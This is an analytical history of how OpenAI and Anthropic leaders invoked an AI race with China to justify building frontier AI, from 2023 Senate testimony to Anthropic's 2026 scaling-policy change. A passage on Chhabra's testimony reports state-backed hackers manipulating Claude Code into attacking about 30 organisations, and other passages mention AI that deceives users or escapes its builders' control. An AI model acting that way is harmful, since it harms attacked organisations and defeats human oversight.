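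## The claim that democracies must lead enters public statements, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023, Altman spoke of democratic leadership before a US Senate subcommittee, though not to explain why OpenAI was building AI. In July, Amodei justified building it to the same subcommittee by saying that if America gave up AI, its adversaries would take it over. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it instead defended being at the frontier as a way to steer the technology. By October 2024, each man had published a plan for democracies to stay ahead.

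### Altman asks for a licence, May 2023

Altman ended his opening statement to the U.S. Senate on 16 May 2023 by saying that powerful AI needed "democratic values" and that "U.S. leadership is critical" for that reason, according to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He did not explain what would go wrong if another country led. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he promised to help policymakers keep the United States in the lead and did not name China.

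Those remarks contain a short version of the argument that democracies must lead, but Altman was describing a goal for national policy. When he explained OpenAI's purpose, he gave its older reasons. He said that fear of the technology doing significant harm was "why we started the company", and he used the argument for gradual deployment to defend releasing models.

Altman mainly asked for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and withdraw the licence from developers who broke its safety standards. He also wanted required tests and independent audits. A licence can slow its holder down, but it can also protect an established company from newcomers, so the request is only modest evidence that Altman would have accepted a disadvantage for the sake of safety.

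Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an international body could work without doing something about China. Altman agreed that China was doing AI research, but said a world organisation was not necessary as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. Earlier in the hearing he had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. He thought the United States could bring other countries into such a system because the supply of advanced chips was limited and America had power over the companies involved. Altman was proposing to use control of chips to get other countries to accept common rules, whereas Amodei argued the following year for using it to keep adversaries behind.

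Altman treated security mainly as protecting OpenAI's property. He wrote that the company kept the weights of its strongest models within OpenAI and Microsoft and guarded against theft by insiders. He did not connect either measure with a foreign government.

### Amodei answers an obvious question, July 2023

In his 25 July testimony, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked a question he called obvious for someone so worried about AI: "why even develop the technology at all?" He answered that AI's benefits would be profound if people could limit the risks, and he repeated Anthropic's frontier-access argument. He also argued that giving up AI in the United States would hand its power and risks to "adversaries who do not share our values".

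This appears to be the first time Anthropic publicly gave rivalry between countries as a reason to build AI. Four months earlier, in *Core views on AI safety*, it had treated such rivalry only as a danger.

Amodei's answer about adversaries explained why the United States should have an AI industry, but not why a company that feared the technology should join it. If Anthropic alone had closed, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have carried on, and the United States would not have given up anything. Competition with adversaries would be a reason for Anthropic to join only if the company made a difference to the American lead, and Amodei did not claim that it did.

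Amodei was more precise about what the lead was for. He asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models on the servers of companies like his, and to make developers pass safety tests before releasing new models. He argued that securing the supply chain would protect America's lead and give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He accepted that the standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". Scott Alexander had guessed that OpenAI privately reasoned in a similar way, but Amodei made the argument openly to Congress, and the restrictions he proposed would have applied to Anthropic.

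His evidence came from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's models could fill in some of the difficult steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and he expected later systems to fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards. This is a reason for strict testing and for keeping powerful models away from hostile groups of any kind. It does not indicate how close any rival country was, and the written testimony does not mention China.

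The senators brought China into the discussion. In the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that and was more concerned about American products ending up in the wrong places, such as a state or criminal group stealing a model that had cost millions of dollars to train. Hawley then asked how a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei replied that a very large share of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage, and that moving production to America would take five to seven years, too long to address dangers he expected in two or three.

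The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked who was closest to the United States in AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had visited the main Chinese institutions a month earlier, named Britain. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the Chinese threat. He said China's developers had mostly built copycat systems, nowhere near as good as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But he also said that China openly intended to lead the world and was probably spending more public money on AI than America was. He had recently sat on a panel at an awards event for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, and estimated that state security was the main customer of about 40 of them.

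Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, agreed that democracies should work together, but he wanted them to share research on defences against rogue AI, with several countries doing it in case one stopped being a democracy. On basic safety rules, he said, "We need to agree with China". Blumenthal moved on without hearing from Amodei. In this exchange, the senators heard about strategy from Bengio and about China's ability from another witness, who thought Americans were exaggerating it.

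### An influence from outside the companies, June 2024

The most detailed argument for a race with China came from someone who had recently left OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on its superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He said his warnings to the board about poor security were part of the reason, which OpenAI denied. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays running to about 165 pages. The argument has five main steps:

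1. If compute and training methods keep improving as they have since GPT-2, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.
2. Developers could then run a vast number of copies, which might compress a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage.
4. China could compete, because it could produce advanced chips in quantity, build power stations faster than America, and steal what it lacked from badly guarded American labs.
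5. The United States should therefore lock down its labs, build the computing power at home or in allied democracies, and eventually bring the work under a government project.

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for safety. He argued that nobody would dare to slow down if a rival was only a few months behind when AI began to improve itself. A lead of a year or two would let the leader spend some of that time making its systems safe. This resembles Amodei's argument for breathing room, but applies to a much shorter and more dangerous period. Aschenbrenner also proposed offering countries outside the leading coalition a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

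He offered evidence for the Chinese threat that neither company had given. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips despite export controls, and China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States had. These facts are much more relevant to what China could build later in the decade than to how good its models were in 2024.

Aschenbrenner cannot have given the companies the idea, since Altman had warned officials about China in 2017 and Amodei had testified in 2023. He expanded a remark into a full programme, with dates and requirements, when investors and officials were looking for one. Altman's article followed seven weeks later and also stressed guarding the labs and building power stations, but anyone running an AI company that summer had their own reasons to want both. Aschenbrenner also had an interest in being believed, because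 he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI.

### Altman's two futures, July 2024

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post opinion article published on 25 July 2024, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments or movements would use it to strengthen their hold on power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He said America was ahead, but its continued leadership was "far from guaranteed". In an Axios interview published the same day, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said that the democratic world had to "win here" and that Washington was not treating the matter seriously enough.

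He had advice for companies as well as for governments, as Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* listed four points:

- stronger security measures
- more physical infrastructure, which in his article meant chiefly data centres and the power stations to run them
- a coherent trade diplomacy for AI
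- new ways of agreeing global norms, for which Altman thought America would have to keep talking to China

Altman's list omits the licensing agency he had urged on the Senate 14 months earlier. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found the argument familiar and the policy proposals more detailed than before, with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group campaigning for AI safety laws, responded the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). He agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but thought the article fell short and wanted Congress to act more decisively on safety. At his next Senate appearance, a May 2025 hearing on winning the race with China, Altman warned lawmakers against letting ill-considered regulations slow American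 AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Altman's claim that there was no third option is hard to reconcile with the one he had described in 2023, in which America used its hold on the chip supply to bring other countries under common standards. His article also leaves out a danger that had worried OpenAI from the beginning, that democracies might win the race and lose control of what they had built. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* he had put that danger next to the danger of an autocratic lead. Read alone, the 2024 article suggests that the main question is who wins the race.

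He cited the Chinese government's aim of becoming the world leader in AI by 2030 and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Both date from 2017, the year of his reported warning to intelligence officials. These ambitions were a reasonable worry, but they don't explain why the argument became urgent in 2024. He did not discuss any Chinese model, although Chinese companies had released several capable ones by then.

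### Amodei's entente, October 2024

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about how AI could cure diseases, reduce poverty and improve people's lives if its developers handled the risks well. In the part on international politics, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, and he feared that it would help dictators with propaganda and surveillance. He argued that people who wanted AI to favour democracy would have to make that happen.

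His proposal, which he called an entente strategy after a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, works as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives it a clear lead, even if only a temporary one.
2. The coalition uses its AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick.
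3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy, which he called the carrot. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. As the coalition grows, its adversaries become isolated, until they do better by accepting the same bargain than by continuing to compete.

Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed, though he said this would be very difficult to achieve.

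The purpose of the lead had changed since Amodei's 2023 testimony. At that time, the lead was meant to make room for strict rules on American companies, and he accepted that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. In the entente strategy, the lead provides military strength and bargaining power, and scaling quickly is part of the method. Some of the difference arises because Amodei had set out to describe what could happen if everything went right. But he recommended the strategy for the present, before anyone knew whether the safety work would succeed, and he did not say when the coalition should use its lead to slow down.

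The physicist Max Tegmark focused on that gap in his reply, *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He wrote that the strategy was gaining support among national security, AI safety and technology people in allied countries, and that some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He considered it fundamentally flawed whatever one's political preferences, and against America's own security interests. He argued that a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system that nobody knows how to control.

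### How the two versions differ

| | Altman, July 2024 | Amodei, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Authoritarian governments, with China and Russia named | Autocracies in general, using AI for conquest, surveillance and propaganda |
| Policy | Better security, more data centres and power, clear trade rules, global norms | Control of the chip supply, rapid scaling, military superiority, shared benefits for countries that join |
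| Role of AI companies | Improve security and build infrastructure with the government | Work closely with democratic governments, without trying to shape the world alone |
| Evidence about China | Its aim of leading by 2030 | None offered for the strategy |

Altman named China as the rival and Amodei did not, but Amodei's plan was harder on China. He wanted to deny adversaries chips, and China was the only adversary with an AI industry large enough for this to matter much. Altman asked for clearer export controls more than for tighter ones. This may be because he had discussed chip factories with the United Arab Emirates government earlier that year, and rules on where American chips could go would affect any such project. Amodei was also far more direct about military power. A few weeks later Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through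 the data company Palantir.

They agreed that companies and governments would have to work together, but Amodei expressed unease about the companies' role and Altman did not. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally, and complained about AI leaders who talked like prophets.

Neither man explained why his own company had to be one of the builders. The race-to-the-top argument had at least required Anthropic to be more careful than its rivals, but the argument for a democratic lead does not. As Amodei describes it, a reckless American lab that scales quickly adds as much to the coalition's advantage as a cautious one, if nothing goes wrong. The argument supports building frontier AI in America, but it gives no special support to a company founded for safety.

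## After DeepSeek: the China argument becomes a policy programme, 2025

When Altman and Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies must lead in AI, neither discussed a Chinese model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was free to download. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT on Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Washington detailed lists of requests, many of which they justified by competition with China.

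### Why Amodei wanted tighter controls after R1

Nine days after DeepSeek released its model, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls had not failed. They might have seemed to if DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply in spite of them. Amodei had already called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

His first argument was that DeepSeek's low costs were normal:

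1. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to train models. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year.
2. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, seven to ten months after comparable American models. Equal quality should by then have cost three or four times less.
3. V3 was weaker than those American models, which he counted as another factor of two.
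4. A training cost about eight times lower would therefore have been on trend.

DeepSeek had reported a cost of about $6 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so outsiders could not check his comparison. If it had cost $30 million, that would be five times DeepSeek's figure. He accepted that figure for the sake of argument, which if anything favoured DeepSeek. R1 impressed him less than V3 because DeepSeek had added a stage of reasoning training, a technique so new that a small amount of spending still produced large gains.

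Amodei also argued that developers do not buy fewer chips when training gets cheaper, because they spend the savings on stronger models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, it might pull ahead by devoting more of its AI to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would take a lead, which might last because AI systems could help to build better ones. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion, some of them probably smuggled. Amodei thought buyers could hide purchases of that size, but not of $100 billion.

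The two arguments are not fully consistent. He wrote that export controls were now "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", but that does not follow if V3 was an expected point on a familiar curve. By his account, the new fact was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings, which is real evidence of Chinese engineers' skill. But on his reasoning, a weak Chinese model would have shown that the controls worked, and a strong one showed how much was at stake, so the size of the gap could hardly have changed his conclusion. A Chinese developer overtaking the leaders with far fewer chips would have seriously undermined his argument, but R1 did not do that.

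Amodei's hope that a temporary lead might become durable resembles Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, except that the pitch was about companies rather than countries. In his 2023 Senate testimony, the lead was meant to allow time for strict standards on American developers. In the DeepSeek essay, he mentions neither such standards nor the danger that powerful AI might not obey its builders. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice he offered as one between American and Chinese ownership of all-powerful AI.

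That criticism fits the essay better than it fits what Amodei said two weeks later. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called the AI summit in Paris a missed opportunity and named three subjects for the next one. He had moved democracies' lead in AI to the top of the list, ahead of his older concerns about security risks, including AI systems that deceive their users, and economic disruption. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to measure the dangers with help from outside evaluators. Both measures would have placed duties on Anthropic.

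### What Anthropic asked for

In February the White House invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March in the administration's vocabulary. In Paris, Amodei had wanted "democratic societies" to lead, but Anthropic now promised to help ensure that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". A presidential order had made "global dominance" in AI official policy six weeks earlier. The submission barely mentioned the coalition of democracies at the centre of Amodei's 2024 strategy. A change of audience explains this well enough, since he was still speaking of democracies elsewhere.

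Anthropic drew a more specific lesson from R1 than Amodei had. In Anthropic's early tests, the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat, but it wanted the government to be able to test future models from any country. This safety argument would apply equally to a careless American developer.

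In December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He supplied the kind of evidence that Amodei's 2024 essay had lacked. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers were probably producing about a hundred times as many. China was far ahead in electricity, adding more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

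Chhabra also described how hackers backed by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. He concluded that defenders needed better AI. The episode is good evidence of hostile intent. But because the hackers used an American model, it supports keeping such users away from American models more directly than it supports building stronger ones.

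The table covers the requests from both documents. A request follows from the China premise if dropping it would help China catch up. It helps the company in any case if it would be good for business even with a harmless Chinese lead.

| Anthropic's request | Follows from the China premise? | Helps Anthropic in any case? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep H20 and H200 chips out of China, fight smuggling, fund enforcement | Yes | Yes, by slowing Chinese rivals |
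| Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | Yes | Yes, but more slowly |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Yes | Slightly, because Anthropic keeps its own weights private |
| Share intelligence with labs and help protect them from spies | Yes | Yes |
| Give the government the means to test foreign and American models | Only for foreign models | Little, and testing might become compulsory |
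| Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Use AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Mainly for defence and intelligence | Yes, through sales |
| Collect better statistics on AI and jobs | No | Hardly |
| Bar Chinese-owned companies from American models across the industry (December) | Yes | Yes, because rivals would lose customers Anthropic had already turned away |
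| Agree voluntary standards for "trusted AI" with allies (December) | Partly | Yes, because Chhabra expected them to make allies prefer American models |

Most of the requests meet both tests, so they are poor evidence of motive. The requests about testing and statistics are better evidence, because Anthropic had little to gain from them. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers "like Anthropic" should have to test for them. The offer was conditional, but it went further than anything OpenAI proposed that month.

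The administration published its plan in July. Anthropic welcomed its support for data centres, federal use of AI and safety testing, and said that much of the plan reflected the March submission. But it kept asking for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

### OpenAI's programme began before R1

OpenAI published its economic blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), on 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have prompted it. In the blueprint, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, compared AI to the early car. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, while American officials built roads and created a national industry. OpenAI wanted Washington to do for AI what it had done for cars, including overriding a "state-by-state tangle" of rules.

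OpenAI's central claim about China was that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that it would "flow to China-backed projects" if the United States did not attract it. Investors could also have built data centres in Europe or the Gulf, or invested in something other than AI. By March OpenAI had raised the figure to "hundreds of billions", but still presented the United States and China-backed projects as the only two destinations.

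On 13 March Lehane (2025) sent OpenAI's proposals to the White House, opening with a quotation from Trump's executive order. He wrote that R1's abilities were at best on a par with those of several American models, but that it was noteworthy as a measure of the competition and showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He also described DeepSeek as state-controlled, whereas Amodei had called its staff smart, curious researchers beholden to an authoritarian government.

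| OpenAI's request | Follows from the China premise? | Helps OpenAI in any case? |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models, and limit liability, for companies that join voluntary federal testing | Weakly | Yes |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | Partly | Yes |
| Keep advanced chips from China, and ban Huawei chips in friendly countries | Yes | Yes |
| Let more countries buy American chips freely, without national caps | Arguable | Yes |
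| Back data centres with loans, tax credits and government purchase guarantees | Yes, if private money falls short | Yes |
| Speed up permits, power lines and gas pipelines | Yes | Yes |
| Buy AI faster, and pay for custom models for classified work | For national security work | Yes |
| Make more government data readable by machines | Partly | Yes |
| Share threat intelligence and speed up security clearances | Yes | Yes |
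| Make AI companies provide compute to public universities | Weakly | No, it would cost OpenAI something |

OpenAI deserves credit for the request about public universities, which proposed a burden on its own industry. The China argument is strongest on power supply, because the gap is large and public. In October OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, a ratio of about eight to one and a little below Chhabra's. OpenAI needed the electricity whatever China did, but the United States may have needed it too.

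### Copyright and state laws

OpenAI argued that training AI models is fair use, the doctrine under which American copyright law allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Lehane added that Chinese developers would train on everything regardless of the law, so if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meyer (2025) gave a sceptical reading of this argument in the title *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*.

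R1 is weak support for OpenAI's request for free access to copyrighted training data. It showed that Chinese engineers could build a strong model, but not that access to copyrighted data explained their success. Competition with China is also a reason to give American developers access to the data, not to make that access free. Developers could pay the owners, or Congress could set a standard fee, and the models would learn from the same books. Licensing might be slow and expensive, which is a serious objection, but it concerns time and expense rather than access. OpenAI also had a legal argument unrelated to China, that its models extract patterns from works instead of reproducing them. If courts accepted that, the company would not need the argument about competing with China.

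The case against state laws starts from the fact that a state can enforce its rules much more easily on a Californian company than on one in China. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and feared a patchwork of conflicting duties. That is a good reason for one national standard, but he instead proposed a federal scheme that companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that joined would receive protection from state laws such as SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on safety plans.

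In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could revoke a developer's licence. A licensing requirement would also have held back American companies and not Chinese ones, so Lehane's argument against state laws counts against OpenAI's earlier proposal as well. Lehane did not mention that OpenAI had changed its position. Anthropic, which took the Chinese threat at least as seriously, asked for help with neither copyright nor state laws. It would have benefited if OpenAI had succeeded on either, so it lost little by not asking. Still, the omission suggests that a company could accept the whole China premise without thinking that it required either measure.

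### OpenAI for Countries

In May OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and offer their citizens localised versions of ChatGPT. Participating countries would help pay. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that global expansion would be one key to making the company's huge investments pay off, and that OpenAI argued it would also help America counter China.

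OpenAI called its offering "democratic AI". Belshaw's *Authoritarian versions of AI used to consolidate power* quotes the examples the company gave at the launch: people choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be 'democratic'?* (2025) found it unclear what the term meant in practice. The first partner, the United Arab Emirates, made it less clear, because hereditary rulers govern the country. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the project there as part of a programme "rooted in democratic values". The partners included G42, the Abu Dhabi company with which Altman had discussed chip factories a year earlier.

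OpenAI's examples of "democratic" AI concern how a country uses AI, not how it chooses its rulers, so a monarchy could in principle qualify. But "democratic" then comes close to meaning "built by Americans". Competition with China justifies the UAE deal better than democracy does. If the UAE would otherwise build on Chinese technology, an American project there denies China a customer and some influence.

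Anthropic had already drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise in its March submission. It warned that authoritarian regimes were using cheap energy to attract American AI companies, and that developers who moved their work to those countries might expose their models to theft or coercion. It cited news reports about data centres in the Middle East.

The companies also disagreed about the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in January to sort countries into three tiers for access to American chips. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps, because it worried that countries short of American technology would turn to China. Anthropic wanted closer checks on the middle tier, where a buyer could order up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. It feared that smugglers would use such orders. Amodei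 addressed OpenAI's worry in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that Chinese chips were a poor substitute because Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia, and that middle-tier countries could still host very large numbers of American chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that they were not a front for China.

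Both views are reasonable, and each company held the one that suited its business. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was about to sell data centres to foreign governments.

### How the companies answered the charge of self-interest

OpenAI mostly replied that its interests matched the country's. Lehane wrote openly about the "Total Addressable Market", a term investors use for everyone who might buy a product, and wanted American diplomats to increase the market share of democratic AI. In an interview that RICentral republished, he said the lead was not guaranteed and many of the blueprint's policies were meant to keep it. If the world will adopt either American or Chinese AI, OpenAI's growth does serve the American side. But the same reasoning would justify anything that helped OpenAI grow, including the copyright request, so a government can't use it to choose among the requests.

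Amodei denied that export controls were "a way to duck the competition", arguing that American companies would have to build better models in any case. He also wrote that he wanted people in China to have the scientific and medical benefits of AI, and that the controls were meant to prevent military dominance. This is a good answer about purpose, but the controls still bring a commercial benefit because they weaken rivals by limiting their chips.

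Amodei's interviewer at the Council said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. In response, Amodei cited the company's interpretability research, which he said had no commercial value for about four years, and its decision to delay the first version of Claude by roughly six months, which let ChatGPT come out first. Both are fair examples of giving something up for safety, but neither concerns China, so they support Anthropic's older reasons for building frontier AI more than the China argument it was then making in Washington.

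In the same interview he said that democracies could pass laws to slow their own companies, but that it was hard to imagine two rival countries slowing down significantly over a technology of such military and economic value. He was more hopeful about narrow cooperation against AI systems that act on their own, which he thought could threaten all of humanity, and said that strong evidence of that danger might make wider cooperation possible. Chhabra did not raise that possibility in his December testimony. He asked how America could keep China behind "for as long as possible", and listed misaligned behaviour among the risks of Chinese models.

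Chhabra gave an example of Anthropic making a sacrifice, which Amodei had not. In September 2025 Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies were based. Chhabra said this put national security ahead of "near-term profit", and he believed no other frontier company had done the same. He then asked Congress and the administration to consider imposing such a restriction on the whole industry, which would have ended Anthropic's disadvantage. Anthropic had still made a sacrifice, because it acted first and could not count on the others having to follow.

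## The lead over China becomes a condition for restraint, January to June 2026

Chhabra's testimony of December 2025 did not settle what America should do with the time it gained by keeping China behind. Anthropic addressed that question in four texts over the next six months. They still treated a lead over rivals as a reason to build frontier AI, but also used it to judge how far a developer could slow down. In the same months, the company fell out with the American government over military uses of Claude, which tested what it meant by a lead for democracies.

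### A buffer to spend on care

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker companion to his hopeful 2024 essay. He thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, and asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses forming a new country in about 2027. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he repeated his view that a country whose AI helped build better AI might be very hard to catch.

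His argument about pace runs as follows:

1. One company cannot stop the technology, because others would build it nearly as fast.
2. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could make them stop.
3. Democracies can slow those countries for a few years by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. This gives democracies a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably.
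5. Regulation and industry standards can then manage the race between companies inside the democracies.

Amodei admitted that building carefully was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. The idea of using a lead to build more carefully goes back to his 2023 testimony to Congress, when he accepted that AI development might slow substantially. In 2026 he revived it in a smaller form. He called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and hoped for "a slight moderation", which export controls would have to make possible.

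This changed the purpose of the argument about competition with authoritarian states. In 2023 and 2024, it explained why somebody in a democracy should build frontier AI. A company could accept that reason and still stop later if its models turned out to be dangerous. A limit on slowing down is more demanding because it applies to every decision about whether to train or release a model. Anthropic's 2023 essay had said that if nobody could control very advanced AI, nobody should build it, and it had made no exception for a race. On the reasoning of January 2026, even learning that nobody could control it might not justify stopping, since China would carry on. Amodei did not go that far. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually become necessary, but he wanted more evidence of imminent, concrete danger before anyone took it.

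The claim that authoritarian governments would never stop is the weakest part of the argument. Amodei again supported it by pointing to the value of AI and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. Yet he also thought that dictatorships might agree to limit AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons, because they do not want mass bioterrorism either. A dictator has at least as much reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, and Amodei had acknowledged in 2025 that strong evidence of that danger might make wider cooperation possible.

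### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On 24 February Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version, from May 2025, had kept Anthropic's original promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes that promise as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of other companies from the stricter measures it recommended to the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. An appendix sets out when it would still delay. The promises there cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Suppose that Anthropic has such a model and cannot yet show that it has contained the danger:

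| Position of competitors | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can contain the danger | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
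| At least one is close and cannot contain the danger | Pause until safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

The old commitment was not absolute either. An insider who took significant responsibility for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the new version, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the 2026 version makes the commitment itself conditional from the start. Ordinary competition is now enough to loosen the rules, whereas the 2023 version allowed much looser rules only in an extreme emergency.

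The promise to delay also lapses once rivals have closed enough of the gap. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic is eight months ahead and regards any lead of more than three months as significant. If its rivals keep working while it waits, it may resume after five months, whether or not it has solved the problem that made it stop. Anthropic did not say how long a lead must be to count as significant. It also decides for itself whether it still has one, and OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival had the same weakness.

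Anthropic's condition refers to "competitors" and names no country, so OpenAI and Google count as much as DeepSeek. If OpenAI were level with Anthropic, a lead of several years over every Chinese lab would not oblige Anthropic to wait. China matters more to Anthropic's promise for the case where all competitors are careful, because one careless Chinese developer with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from it. Restraint therefore depends on the lead of democracies over autocracies in Amodei's January essay, but on Anthropic's lead over all its competitors in the February policy.

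### Why Anthropic said it changed

Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in an interview with Time magazine, which Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quoted. He said the company felt "that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

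This is the frontier-access argument again, applied to the decision to stop. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of a forecast. There is a case for acting early, since a company that rewrites its promise in the middle of a pause will look as if it is cheating. Still, the test is whether new evidence came before the change. Anthropic had shown that rivals were declining to make equally strong promises, but not that its own promise had harmed it.

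Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and disappointment with what its old policy had achieved. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a CNN report, quoted the company's explanation that the policy had been meant to start a race to the top, and understood the company to be suggesting that this had not happened. Mowshowitz, however, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on his blog thezvi, accepted that the policy had helped bring about the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that California and New York had then written the idea of such frameworks into law. The policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, or quick action by governments.

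Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for openly announcing that it would not keep its old commitments. But he thought it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make it harder to trust Anthropic and harder to build trust between labs and governments. The insider conceded part of this, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. This was a better answer than critics received after Claude 3, when only individual employees replied to similar complaints.

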